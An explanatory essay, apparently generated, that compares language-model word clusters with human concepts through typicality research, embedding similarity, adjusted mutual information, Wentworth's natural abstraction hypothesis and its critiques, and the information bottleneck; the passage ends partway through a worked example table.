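# Do word clusters in language models reflect the same abstraction process as human concepts?

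## What exactly is being compared?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict words. It assigns each word a list of numbers, and words with related meanings have similar lists. People also sort the world into kinds. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, very different minds should arrive at much the same kinds because the world itself makes certain summaries useful. If groups of similar words inside a model match the groups people form, that might be evidence for the hypothesis.

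*(Google) News Embedding NAvigator (NENA)* (Schütze, 2017) provides online lists of each word's nearest neighbours in word2vec, a program that represents words as numbers learned from Google News articles. The nearest neighbours of "robins" are goldfinches, the singular "robin", rose-breasted grosbeaks, purple finches, redpolls, juncos, white-throated sparrows and Carolina wrens. The list for the singular is messier in Merriam-Webster's *Related Words for robin*, which the dictionary compiles automatically from published text. It includes wren, sparrow, blackbird and finch, but also carol, mary, ross and bruce, because Robin is a person's name. It also includes "baskin", presumably from the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins.

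People group birds too, and they have firm views about which are good examples, usually small perching songbirds such as the robin, with the penguin ranked much lower. A robin is a small songbird, so the neighbours of "robins" would be small songbirds whether or not the model had anything like a centre for the category "bird". Their resemblance to the birds people favour is therefore weaker evidence of such a centre than it seems. *Evolution of emotion semantics* (2021), a study of how word meanings change, tried to estimate from text how typical each bird is, but did not recover the human pattern.

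### Concepts, categories and words

A concept is whatever a mind uses to treat many different things as instances of one kind, and a category is the collection of things that fall under that concept. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that categories have more structure than a definition allows. When she asked people how good an example of its category each item was, they gave graded answers, rating an orange a better fruit than a squash and a robin a better bird than a bat. Psychologists call this grading typicality. In 1978, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg showed that the edges of categories are graded too, so that a dress is clearly clothing but a band-aid is a doubtful case.

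In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) turned these old ratings into a machine-readable set of 1,049 items in 34 categories so they could compare them with language models. Rosch explained the ratings by proposing that people organise a category around its best examples, or prototypes. A rival account is that people store particular instances they have met. The ratings are valid under either account, so researchers can compare them with models without deciding between the two.

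Words are different from concepts. Lake and Murphy, in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2021), describe a word's meaning as a pointer into what a person knows. In their example, a woman says she will miss a reception because of Fred, and adds that Fred is her dog. She doesn't need to explain further, because her listener knows that dogs need feeding and letting out. People also use concepts without words, as when someone sees a dog and reaches down to pet it. Words can also change concepts. A parent who corrects a child's "cow" to "goat" may prompt the child to form a new concept.

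Words also don't match concepts one to one, so a list of words that lie close together is not yet a list of concepts. ConceptNet, a public database of links between words, connects "robin" with a bird, Batman, the names Robert and Roberta, and "round robin".

"Abstraction" also has several meanings. In *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction*, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli recount six senses distinguished by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, and they study two everyday ones: "glory" is more abstract than "banana" because nobody can see or touch it, and "animal" is more abstract than "fish" because it is more general. The natural abstraction hypothesis uses a different sense, in which an abstraction is a summary that discards most detail about a thing and keeps what some class of predictions requires. For example, someone who knows only that an object is a bird cannot say what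 colour it is, but can predict feathers and eggs.

### Words as lists of numbers

Language models work with tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For each token, the model stores a list of numbers called an embedding, or vector. *Word Embedding Demo* (2020), UMass course material, opens a file of GloVe embeddings, a widely used ready-made set. The file has 400,000 entries, and the entry for "the" is a list of 50 numbers beginning 0.418, 0.24968, −0.41242. A reader can't interpret the individual numbers but can get information by comparing one word's list with another's.

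That information comes from usage. The distributional hypothesis, which goes back to the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s, is that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. In "Chris bit into the juicy ___ and then put it on the kitchen counter", the missing word could be "plum" or "orange", and both words fit many other gaps like this one. Training a model to predict words tends to give such words similar vectors. The hypothesis is about text and meaning, and doesn't by itself cover how people form concepts.

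The usual measure of closeness between two vectors u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) score about 0.71.

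A high similarity score can reflect more than one relation between words. Lake and Murphy looked up the words closest to "dog" in several models. In Latent Semantic Analysis, a method from the 1990s, they include "barked", "wagging", "leash" and "kennel". These words are associated with dogs, but a kennel is not similar to a dog. A later model that learned from 630 billion words gave "dogs" (0.85), "puppy" (0.79), "canine" (0.74) and "cat" (0.71), which are much nearer to what a person would call similar in meaning. So what it means for two words to be close depends on the model and the text it learned from. The same ambiguity applies to word clusters, which are groups of words whose vectors lie closer to one another than to those of other words.

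Embeddings of this sort are static, meaning each word has the same vector in every sentence. "Bank" gets a single vector for the river's edge and the financial institution. Newer models start with a static embedding and revise it layer by layer using the surrounding words, which produces a contextual representation. Lake and Murphy tested this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In "She swims toward the bank", the vector for "bank" had a similarity of 0.74 with "shore" and 0.48 with "treasury". In "She deposits it at the bank", the similarity was 0.51 with "shore" and 0.55 with "treasury". The vector shifts towards the right neighbours, but Lake and Murphy point out that this falls well short of representing what a river bank is. *Shades of meaning* (2023) reports that such models' representations also distinguish words with several unrelated meanings from words with related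 meanings, in line with how dictionaries classify them.

Researchers then look for groups among the vectors, often with an algorithm called k-means. They choose the number of groups, K, and the algorithm places K centres among the vectors. It assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

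### Measuring agreement

The next step is to quantify how well two groupings of the same words agree, one from people and one from a model. The standard tools for this come from information theory.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, which one can think of as well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. If someone picks one of eight words at random, the entropy is 3 bits, because three questions that each halve the remaining options will identify the word.

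Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose that four of the eight words are birds (robin, sparrow, wren, penguin) and four are furniture (chair, table, sofa, lamp). Learning that the chosen word is a bird cuts the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, so the category provides 1 bit of information about the word. Identifying one of the 1,049 items in Shani and colleagues' set takes about 10 bits. Knowing which of 34 categories the item belongs to provides at most about 5 of those bits, and the rest is detail that the category leaves out.

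Mutual information also works between two groupings, but even random groups share a little of it by luck. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) takes the luck out:

AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

I is the mutual information between the groupings, E is its average when the items are shuffled at random with the group sizes fixed, and H is the average entropy of the two groupings. Identical groupings score 1, and groupings that agree no better than chance score about 0. The correction for chance can be large. Suppose a model groups the eight words correctly except that it swaps "penguin" and "lamp". Six of the eight are still in the right group, but I is only 0.189 bits. With so few words, random shuffling alone gives an average of 0.115 bits, so the AMI is about 0.08.

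### Four claims inside one question

The claim that models and people share "the same abstraction process" combines at least four claims, any of which could be true while another is false.

The mildest is that the two produce the same groups. AMI tests this directly, and it requires nothing about how either side got there.

A stronger claim is that language models and people strike the same balance between detail and simplicity. Every grouping loses some detail, and two systems can group the same animals as birds while keeping very different amounts of information about each one. A person who groups robins and penguins together still knows that a robin is a much better example of a bird.

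One can also claim that people and language models draw on the same source of information. People learn about birds by watching and hearing them, and partly by being told about them. Most language models learn from text that people wrote. This claim matters most to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which explains agreement by supposing that both learners summarise the same facts about the world. If a model has merely copied people's summary, the agreement is real but supports the hypothesis much less.

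Finally, people and models might use the groups in the same way once they have formed them. People use their concept of a dog to make inferences and to act. Lake and Murphy list things that word meanings must enable people to do, including describing what they see, following instructions, understanding new phrases such as "apartment dog", and changing their beliefs when they are told something. The corresponding claim about a model is that its later computation depends on the cluster, so the cluster is more than a pattern that researchers can find among its vectors.

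One of these claims can be true when the others are false. Suppose a museum keeps its stuffed robin, sparrow, wren and penguin on shelf 1 and its chair, table, sofa and lamp on shelf 2, and a program sorts the eight words by shelf number alone. Its groups match a person's perfectly, with an AMI of 1. But the program's only information about each item is its shelf number, so it treats the robin and the penguin as identical. The groups match because a curator who already had the concept of a bird did the abstracting when assigning the shelves. The program also doesn't use the groups in any later step, such as inferring that a wren probably lays eggs.

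Real models are much richer than the storeroom program, but their results also depend on what is compared. Shani and colleagues ran k-means on the vectors of more than 40 models and compared the clusters with human categories. Every model's clusters matched the human categories better than chance. The average AMI was about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 for contextual ones at each model's best layer. They also tested whether the models reproduce typicality, such as whether "robin" lies closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. For most models, the rank correlation with human ratings was below 0.2, on a scale where 1 means the two orderings match and 0 means they are unrelated.

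A vector space can capture how typical an object is of its category, so using vectors does not in itself explain that gap. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) derived vectors from people's judgements about objects, and closeness to the middle of a category tracked typicality with a median correlation of 0.55. The models' spaces mostly hold much less of this detail, at least when it is measured by distance to the category's name.

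The four claims are worth testing only if the clusters are real. Clusters are artefacts if their structure comes from the measuring method, the model's architecture or the frequency of words, and not from anything learned about meaning. K-means splits even random numbers into K groups, and Shani and colleagues set K to the number of human categories, so only the membership of the groups was a finding. An AMI well above zero rules out arbitrary splitting, but the agreement could still come from something other than meaning. For example, a model may cut "blackbird" and "bluebird" into pieces that include "bird", which could pull their vectors together whatever the words mean. Schütze's site lists words related by spelling separately from words related by context. Shani and colleagues partly address the spelling problem, as their results correlated with neither the number of tokens nor the way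 the models cut words into pieces.

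## What does it mean for a concept to be a summary of distant information?

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason why two learners might form the same groups without copying each other. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed it in 2021. One of his illustrations is a gear in a gearbox. The gear contains an enormous number of atoms, all jiggling differently, but predicting the other gears takes only one number, the angle through which this gear has turned. Each atom's jiggling disturbs its neighbours and then disappears in the general noise. The angle is distant information because it describes one part of the world and helps to predict parts far from it.

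Information can be distant in time as well as in space. When balls bounce in a closed box, their total energy, their number and the volume of the box stay constant. After a long time, nothing else about their starting state helps predict what they are doing. Physicists describe a gas with these three quantities, or with temperature, density and pressure, which contain the same information.

Wentworth thinks that everyday concepts such as "tree" work the same way. He points out that if the Earth blew up and left a single tree, much of its DNA sequence would predict nothing anywhere else. As long as there are forests, the sequence that trees share helps predict other, distant trees, so it can be part of a natural concept.

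Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same summaries. He regards the first two as questions for experiment and hopes that theorems will settle part of the third.

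Any of these claims could be true without the others. The world might have compact summaries that people ignore, or people and machines might share concepts for reasons unrelated to distance. So a match between a model's word clusters and human categories is at most evidence for convergence. It doesn't show whether the shared categories summarise distant information.

### Why most detail disappears on the way

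A tiny error in the angle of one billiard ball grows with every collision. An observer who starts out slightly unsure of that angle soon has no idea where any of the balls are. Mathematicians call this growth of small uncertainties chaos. Uncertainty about the total energy doesn't grow, because collisions conserve energy.

Nate Soares, who reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023, explained why this should make very different minds agree. To predict the velocity of particle number 57 in a gas after a long time, someone with near-perfect knowledge of the starting positions and vast computing power could simulate every collision. Anyone with much less than that, however clever, can do no better than a standard bell-shaped spread of velocities whose width depends on the average energy. Since no concept short of the full simulation improves on energy, a human and a far more capable machine would both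 have to use energy or something equivalent to it.

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth extended the idea from gases to anything that passes information along in steps. The name comes from the party game in which each player whispers a message to the next. Suppose the message is a single yes or no, and each player mishears it one time in ten. The first listener receives about 0.53 bits of the original 1 bit of information. The tenth has the right answer only about 55% of the time and receives less than a hundredth of a bit. But if the message is longer and every player keeps the number of words the same, the last player still knows how many words the original had.

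In the proof, M₀ is the original message and Mₙ is the message after n steps. The mutual information between them can't rise from one step to the next, because a player can't restore what earlier players lost. Since it also can't fall below zero, it must eventually level off. After that, each step passes on the surviving information about M₀ almost perfectly.

Wentworth then showed that perfect transmission requires a deterministic constraint, which is a feature of the message that is exactly the same before and after a step:

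fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

Here f picks out the feature, such as the number of words, which contains all the information the message still has about M₀. In the physical world, layers of matter or moments in time take the place of the players. A thermometer across the room from a toaster responds to the toaster only through the layers of air between them. Physics is local, so there are always such layers between distant things.

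Repeated copying can preserve information in a group of copies even when any single line of copies would lose it. Suppose someone cuts two new strings to match the length of an old one, with an error of about a millimetre each time, and throws the old one away. They then do the same with each new string, and so on. In a single line of copies, the errors would build up to about 10 millimetres after 100 cuts. But because the number of strings doubles each generation, the new errors largely cancel in the average, which stays within about a millimetre of the original length however many generations go by. Everyday concepts such as "tree" probably depend more on information surviving through copying than on exact conservation, since individual trees die.

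The theorem is more limited than its applications suggest. One reader of *The Telephone Theorem* commented that the mathematics was close to a tautology, because it amounts to saying that one can't go on losing information for ever. The reader wanted a way to find the quantities that survive, as pressure does in a gas, in systems that physicists haven't already worked out. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) gave a full formal proof of the theorem in *Natural Abstractions*, but stressed that it applies only in the limit of infinite distance.

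### When two minds must share a concept

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts with two minds, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same part of the world. Both models include two things that Alice and Bob can observe, X₁ and X₂, such as separate portions of a gas. Each model also includes a latent variable, an unobserved quantity used to explain the observations.

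The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a problem about such models famous. Two models can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different quantities inside. So the question is when Alice can be certain that someone could work out her latent variable from Bob's, whatever Bob's happens to be. The answer has two conditions. The first is mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

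Λ is the latent variable, and the vertical bar means "given that one knows". Once someone knows Λ, learning X₁ tells them nothing more about X₂. For example, a die's loading mediates between its rolls in this way. If a die may be loaded, early rolls help predict later ones, but they don't help someone who already knows exactly how it is loaded.

The other condition is redundancy:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

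H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. For example, the colour of a bicycle's frame is redundant across a photograph, since any small patch of the frame shows it.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable part of the gas gives the same temperature reading, and once we know the temperature, the molecules in one part provide no further information about those in another.

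Suppose a machine tosses a coin to choose red or blue, puts a ball of that colour in each of two boxes, and stamps each ball with its own random serial number. The colour is a natural latent because it explains everything the boxes have in common, given that the serial numbers are unrelated, and because opening either box reveals it. The combination "colour and first serial number" also mediates between the boxes, but it isn't redundant, because opening the second box doesn't reveal the first ball's number. "There is a ball in each box" is redundant, because it's always true, but it doesn't mediate.

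The central theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. In the boxes example, if a quantity fully explains the link between the two balls, anyone who knows that quantity can work out the colour from it. Intuitively, the boxes share information only through the mediator, so the colour, which is in both boxes, must have come through it.

The exact version has a short proof. Let Λ be any mediator and let R be anything redundant, meaning that R can be computed from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Given Λ, the observations X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two computed copies of R are independent too. Since the copies are also always equal, they can have only one value for any given value of Λ, so Λ determines R.

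It follows that two natural latents over the same observations must be equivalent. Suppose Alice and Bob each have one. Alice's is a mediator and Bob's is redundant, so Alice's determines Bob's. Since both latents have both properties, the same argument shows that Bob's determines Alice's. The two latents may have different names or units, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but they contain the same information.

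If Alice's latent is natural, she can recover it from any mediator Bob uses, even one that isn't natural because it includes extra detail, such as "colour and first serial number". Only a natural latent gives her this guarantee. Bob could use the whole of X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially explains its own link with X₂, or he could use the whole of X₂. Alice's latent must be recoverable in both cases, which is what redundancy means.

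The theorem allows for errors, since real cases are approximate. Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. Unless the coin is very nearly fair, both batches have the same majority. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, which is the redundancy error. The mediation error is zero, because the bias explains all the flips. According to the theorem, knowing the bias must then leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, which is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

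These results depend on strong assumptions. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and must divide what they see into the same two parts. Each must also have a latent variable that fully explains the connection between the parts. A natural latent must also exist, which isn't always the case. An exact one exists only if either part determines some shared feature with certainty and the parts are otherwise unrelated. This is the same deterministic constraint as in the telephone theorem.

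A person who watches birds and a language model that reads about them don't obviously meet these assumptions. They don't observe the same things, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them until someone finds observations that both predict equally well. Sentences are a candidate, but then the natural latents would be natural over sentences, and we would need a further argument to connect them with birds.

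The theorem also doesn't show that minds will use natural latents when they exist. Wentworth and Lorell give two plausible but informal reasons to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a mind that can use only a limited amount of information to make predictions would tend to keep it and drop everything else. It is also the largest redundant quantity, so a mind that can't rely on any single input would tend to keep track of it.

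### From shared concepts to words

In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell applied an earlier version of this mathematics to the meanings of words. They started from the observation that children often learn roughly what a word means from a few examples, and sometimes from one.

A child could not learn a word from examples if the word could mean anything. Suppose a child's view of a scene contains a million bits. There are then 2^1,000,000 possible scenes, and a possible meaning is any rule that sorts them into those the word fits and those it doesn't. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such rules. A child choosing among them all would need 2^1,000,000 bits of evidence, which means far more examples than there are atoms in the known universe. So the child must have narrowed the possibilities to a small number before hearing the word.

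This is a good argument that people share a small stock of possible meanings, but it doesn't show where the stock comes from. Children might have it because the world has few natural summaries, or because they inherit similar brains that favour certain groupings. Chan, Lang and Jenner note for the same reason that similarities between human minds are only weak evidence about minds in general. Telling the two explanations apart requires a learner that isn't human, which is partly why language models are interesting here.

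The post's first model of meaning is that words point to clusters of things. Children sort what they see into clusters, and then one labelled example is enough to attach a word to each cluster. For two people, Alice and Bob, to communicate this way, their clusters must match. Wentworth and Lorell checked whether they would, using a classic dataset of about 150 iris flowers. It gives the length and width of each flower's petals and sepals (the leaf-like parts under the petals).

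Alice and Bob were two runs of the same clustering program from different starting points. The program assumes that each flower belongs to one of several groups, and that within a group each measurement follows its own bell curve, independently of the others. The four measurements are the observations, and the group label is the latent variable. Mediation holds exactly inside each model because the program assumes this independence.

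In this version, redundancy means that one can still work out the label after ignoring any single measurement. This is easier to satisfy than the 2025 condition, which requires every measurement alone to reveal the label. The table shows how many bits of information about the label are lost in each run by ignoring a measurement.

| Measurement ignored | First run (Alice) | Second run (Bob) |
|---|---|---|
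| Sepal length | 0.0211 | 0.034 |
| Sepal width | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Petal length | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Petal width | 0.089 | 0.177 |
| Sum, as stated in the post | 0.168 | 0.246 |

Some flowers lie between groups, so even with all four measurements there is some doubt about the label. It averages 0.099 bits in each run. To get the theoretical limit on how much Alice's label can differ from Bob's, one adds Alice's redundancy errors to the doubt in both runs:

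0.168 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.366 bits

This is the most uncertainty about Alice's label that should remain for someone who knows Bob's. In the other direction, the limit is 0.246 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.444 bits. Wentworth and Lorell measured the remaining uncertainty directly and found 0.222 bits in each direction. The labels contain about 1.57 bits, roughly what three groups of nearly equal size would give, so knowing one run's label removes about 86% of the uncertainty about the other's.

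The theory gave correct limits on real data, and the two runs agreed more closely than the limits required. But Alice and Bob ran the same program on the same flowers, using the same four measurements, which made agreement easier. A person and a machine that described flowers in different terms would first have to agree on what to measure. The limits also assume that both runs predict the same distribution of new flowers, but their predictions differed, and the post gives no way to measure how much that matters. Mediation also doesn't hold exactly for the flowers themselves, because within a species, irises with longer petals tend to have wider ones.

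The clusters in this example also differ from word clusters in a language model. Each point in the iris data is a flower, and each cluster corresponds to one word. In a model's vector space, each point is a word or a piece of one, and a cluster of "robin", "sparrow" and "wren" corresponds at best to "bird". So evidence that clusters of things are natural latents doesn't necessarily apply to clusters of words.

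Wentworth and Lorell say that a cluster label is far too simple a model for most everyday words, and they sketch a richer one for solid objects. A teacup has a vast number of particles, but while it stays rigid, two summaries are enough to describe them: the cup's shape and its path through space. The shape can be worked out from the cup at any moment. If the cup moves at random for long enough, its shape is also the only thing about its earlier state that helps predict its later state. So the shape is natural over time. The path is natural over the particles, since following any one particle shows how the whole cup moves. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that nouns such as "teacup" refer to clusters of shapes, and that words for motion, such as "free fall", refer to clusters of paths.

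The advantage of this sketch is that it starts with how close things are in space and time, which different minds may well agree on. But to sort shapes into teacups and pebbles, a mind also has to compare them by certain features, and the post doesn't specify which. The definition also has trouble with several objects, because it lumps all their shapes into one quantity. The post presents the sketch as an illustration and states that nothing about it has been proved.

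### What the theorems leave open

Chan, Lang and Jenner observe that discussions of the hypothesis sometimes conflate the idea that many kinds of mind learn similar abstractions with the idea that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. When they reviewed the work in 2023, no theorem showed that any kind of mind would learn such abstractions, that only a small amount of information survives at a distance, or that this information divides into separate concepts. They thought some of these claims were likely to be true, based on examples and intuition, but warned readers not to count the existing theorems as support.

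Wentworth accepted most of this. He had earlier written that the theorems more or less proved abstractability, and he now said he had been overexcited. He had assumed that deterministic constraints would be low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers would be enough to express them, because they tend to be in physics. He conceded that this may not be true in general. For example, if every player in the whispering game passed on a perfect copy of an encyclopaedia, the constraint would be exact, but the summary would be as long as the original.

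The missing result about separate concepts matters because the speed and the temperature of a gear are both redundant, and so is any mixture of them, such as twice the speed plus the temperature. The mathematics Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed defines all the redundant information at once and gives no reason to prefer speed and temperature over their mixtures. Wentworth argued informally for separate concepts in 2021, in response to commenters on his original proposal. He said that natural concepts form a roughly discrete set, with nothing that is almost but not quite the concept of a tree. He compared this to clustering, where different programs may draw the edges of a cluster slightly differently but find one of a few groupings, not a smooth range. He also argued that people couldn't work out what someone else means by a word from a few examples if the concept had countless near neighbours.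 This second argument supports discreteness in human concepts, but discreteness in the concepts of other minds remains a conjecture.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, condensation, is a rival formal account that does divide shared information into pieces. It treats concepts as a way of filing information about many observations, so that someone with a question about a few of them needs to read little that is irrelevant. Each piece is filed under the set of observations it helps describe. Eisenstat's results are about when two good filing systems for the same observations must have approximately matching pieces. His account therefore also assumes that the two minds start with the same observations.

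Soares liked the aim of the work but found the mathematics weaker than Wentworth's descriptions of it. The theorem he examined most closely held only for infinitely many variables, and he couldn't derive anything useful from it about finite cases. He argued that such a theorem can't explain the concept of a window, because there are only finitely many windows. He also worried that the explanation might be circular. If the concept of a window consists of what one could infer about one window by looking at all the others, one must already know which things are windows.

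Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that a gear's speed matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy, so it would be irrelevant detail in a theorem about infinite distance. Wentworth agreed that a finite theory was needed and admitted that it was proving harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorem largely answers this objection because it applies to as few as two observations and bounds the errors. The worry about circularity remains, because someone still has to choose the observations.

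The choice of variables can determine whether there is any shared concept. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles on a line that are either both on the left or both on the right. If we describe them by their two positions, the information about their side is redundant, because either position is enough to determine it. But we can describe them equally well by the midpoint between them and the gap from one to the other, and physicists use both descriptions. In the second description, only the midpoint determines the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

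Wentworth replied that nature does provide a preferred description. Things interact with what is near them, so a mind should treat each small region of space and time as a unit and not mix distant regions. How the mind describes each region internally doesn't affect the result. His critics answered that it is reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass, although this mixes distant regions. Wentworth's argument is more convincing for creatures with eyes and ears, whose senses already divide the world by place, than for a learner whose only input is text, because words that are close together in a text needn't be about things that are close together in the world.

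### How much depends on the observer?

Different minds might use different summaries even if the world offers a fixed set of them. In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Harwood challenges the idea that a wide variety of minds should converge and argues, much as an earlier post did, that natural abstractions depend on the observer. Even people from different cultures can think about the same sea differently. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought the island was a refuge in case of trouble, which makes little sense because the island can be entirely imaginary. The navigators had great difficulty with maps drawn from above.

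Wentworth claims that a mind's values and experience determine which natural abstractions it learns, but not which ones are available. People on an island near the equator may never form a concept of snow. If they encounter snow, though, they can learn the concept quickly, and will then have the same concept as everyone else.

This reply protects the hypothesis but makes it harder to test. If two minds with different concepts have always just chosen differently from the same set of available concepts, it's hard to see what could show that no such set exists. In debate about the hypothesis, someone asked what strong evidence against it would look like if systems that hadn't converged didn't count. One possible answer is to measure, independently of any mind, which information about a system matters far away, and then check whether the minds that need to predict distant things have learned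 it. Wentworth originally planned to build a tool for this, which he compared to a thermometer for abstractions. Chan, Lang and Jenner noted that by 2023 there had been no major experiment of this sort.

A commenter on the 2021 proposal distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. In the "useful" version, the world has compact summaries that are good for prediction, and a capable mind will find plenty of them. In the "unique" version, there is only one natural set, so any two capable minds will have the same one. The commenter accepted the useful version but doubted the unique one, since rival schools of science can describe the same phenomenon in different terms. The theorem about natural latents supports uniqueness in a limited sense, because there is only one natural latent, up to relabelling, for a given pair of observations. Different pairs can have different natural latents, and the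 theorem gives no reason to prefer one pair over another. The useful version would be enough to explain why a model's clusters often overlap with human categories, but only the unique version would give us reason to expect them to coincide.

Some concepts also seem to depend more on people than on the things they describe. Another commenter thought it plausible that "tree" is natural but was less sure about "justice". That concept probably reflects human social instincts and a long, accidental evolutionary history, so a mind that learned only from rocks, weather and plants would have no reason to form it.

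The same commenter suggested how such a concept could still become natural, and Wentworth agreed. Once powerful agents act on a concept, it leaves traces everywhere and helps to predict distant events. For example, courts, laws and protests make the concept of justice useful for predicting what people will do. But this makes the hypothesis harder to test with language models. Human writing is full of traces of human concepts, so learning those concepts helps a model predict the writing, whether or not they correspond to natural divisions in the physical world.

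### Concepts, words and text

Wentworth says that the hypothesis is about concepts, not words. Asking what people attach words to is only a handy way to find candidates for natural concepts, because words and concepts don't match one to one. Definitions aren't a reliable guide either. American law once held that a landowner also owned the air above the land without limit, until aeroplanes made the rule unworkable. In Wentworth's view, the old definition had described the natural concept of owning land poorly, and aeroplanes exposed the flaw without changing the concept.

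A language model trained only on text can learn about trees or gears only from how people write about them. If "robin" lies near both "wren" and "batman", that doesn't show that the concept of a robin is unnatural, since the mixture may come from the word, which names both a bird and Batman's sidekick. A tidy cluster doesn't show that a concept is natural either, because the tidiness may come from the way people write.

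Two variables can also contain the same information but store it differently. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a code that is easy to apply but practically impossible to undo. By the standards of information theory, a coded message contains everything in the original, but nobody can read it. Under the theorems, two latent variables are equivalent if each determines the other, however much computation it takes to get from one to the other. Wentworth agreed that this was a real gap and said he was spending most of his time on it.

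The gap is especially wide for word clusters because the theorems about natural latents don't cover the distance between vectors. Two models could contain exactly the same information about birds while one placed "robin" next to "sparrow" and the other placed them far apart. So we need a separate explanation for why related words lie close together in real models.

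## Why do language models place related words close together?

A program that learns only from text can learn about cats only from the words that appear around "cat", such as "fur", "vet" and "purred", and how often each one appears. Many of the same words appear around "dog". Training compresses these records into a short list of numbers for each word, and the most efficient way to compress two nearly identical records is to give them nearly the same list. Researchers worked out the basic idea with nouns and verbs about twenty years before word2vec.

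### Grouping nouns by their verbs

Pereira, Tishby and Lee (1993), in *Distributional Clustering of English Words*, wanted to estimate how likely a noun is to be the object of a particular verb, as "gun" is in "fire the gun". Counting isn't enough, because there are far more possible pairs than any collection of text contains, and many sensible pairs appear rarely or never. They therefore also used evidence from similar nouns. If a noun has never followed a certain verb but the nouns most like it often have, the pair is probably plausible.

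One experiment used the 64 nouns that most often appeared as the object of "fire" in a year of Associated Press news. Together, these nouns were objects of 2,147 different verbs. The program's only information about each noun was how its appearances as an object were divided among those verbs.

To decide which nouns belong together, Pereira and his co-authors measured what it costs to replace a noun's own proportions, p, with the average proportions of a group, q:

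D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p / q)

The sum over all the verbs is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when p and q are identical and grows as the average describes the noun less accurately. With base-2 logarithms, it is the number of bits lost by using the average.

The procedure starts with all the nouns in one group. A setting called β controls how much the divergences count. As β rises, the group eventually splits in two, and the new groups then split in turn. For "fire", the first split separated weapons from people who might lose their jobs. The second divided the weapons into projectiles and guns, though less sharply, possibly because the news stories contained too few contexts that distinguish them. A noun can belong partly to several groups.

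These groups look sensible, but people are good at finding sense in lists of words, so a harder test is whether the groups help predict text the program hasn't seen. For the 1,000 most frequent nouns, Pereira and colleagues used 756,721 verb–object pairs for training and kept 81,240 for testing. Predictions improved until there were 206 groups and then got worse. Having too few groups averages very different nouns together, while having too many bases each average on so little evidence that it reflects accidents of the training text. Merging similar nouns therefore gave better predictions than keeping every distinction. The groups also provided more than one bit of information about which verbs go with another 1,000 nouns that weren't used to form them.

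### The information bottleneck

Every summary leaves something out, and whether that matters depends on what the summary is for. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) uses speech as an example. A transcript is far smaller than a recording and keeps all the words, but it's a poor summary for someone who wants to identify the speaker.

Let X be the thing to summarise, Z the summary, and Y whatever the summary should help to predict. The information bottleneck chooses the Z that makes this quantity as small as possible:

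I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term is the number of bits the summary keeps about the original, which should be small. The second contains the number of bits it provides about Y, which should be large, and β sets how much those bits count relative to the bits kept. If β is zero, only the first term matters, so the best summary puts everything in one group. If β is very large, even tiny differences are worth keeping. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) describes raising β as tracing out a curve along which both numbers of bits increase.

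For word clusters, X is a word, Y is the context in which it appears, and Z is the word's group. Pereira, Tishby and Lee had picked the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it was a natural measure of difference. Tishby and colleagues later justified that choice by showing that the divergence follows from the formula.

### A worked example

Suppose a small collection of text contains three words in three contexts, with these counts:

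| Word | fur | vet | engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| dog | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 14 |

Each word and each context occurs 16 times. Before the word is known, the uncertainty about the context is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Knowing the word reduces it by 0.514 bits on average. The next table shows how much of that information remains when words are merged.

| Grouping | Cost: bits kept about the word | Benefit: bits about the context | Bits about the context lost |
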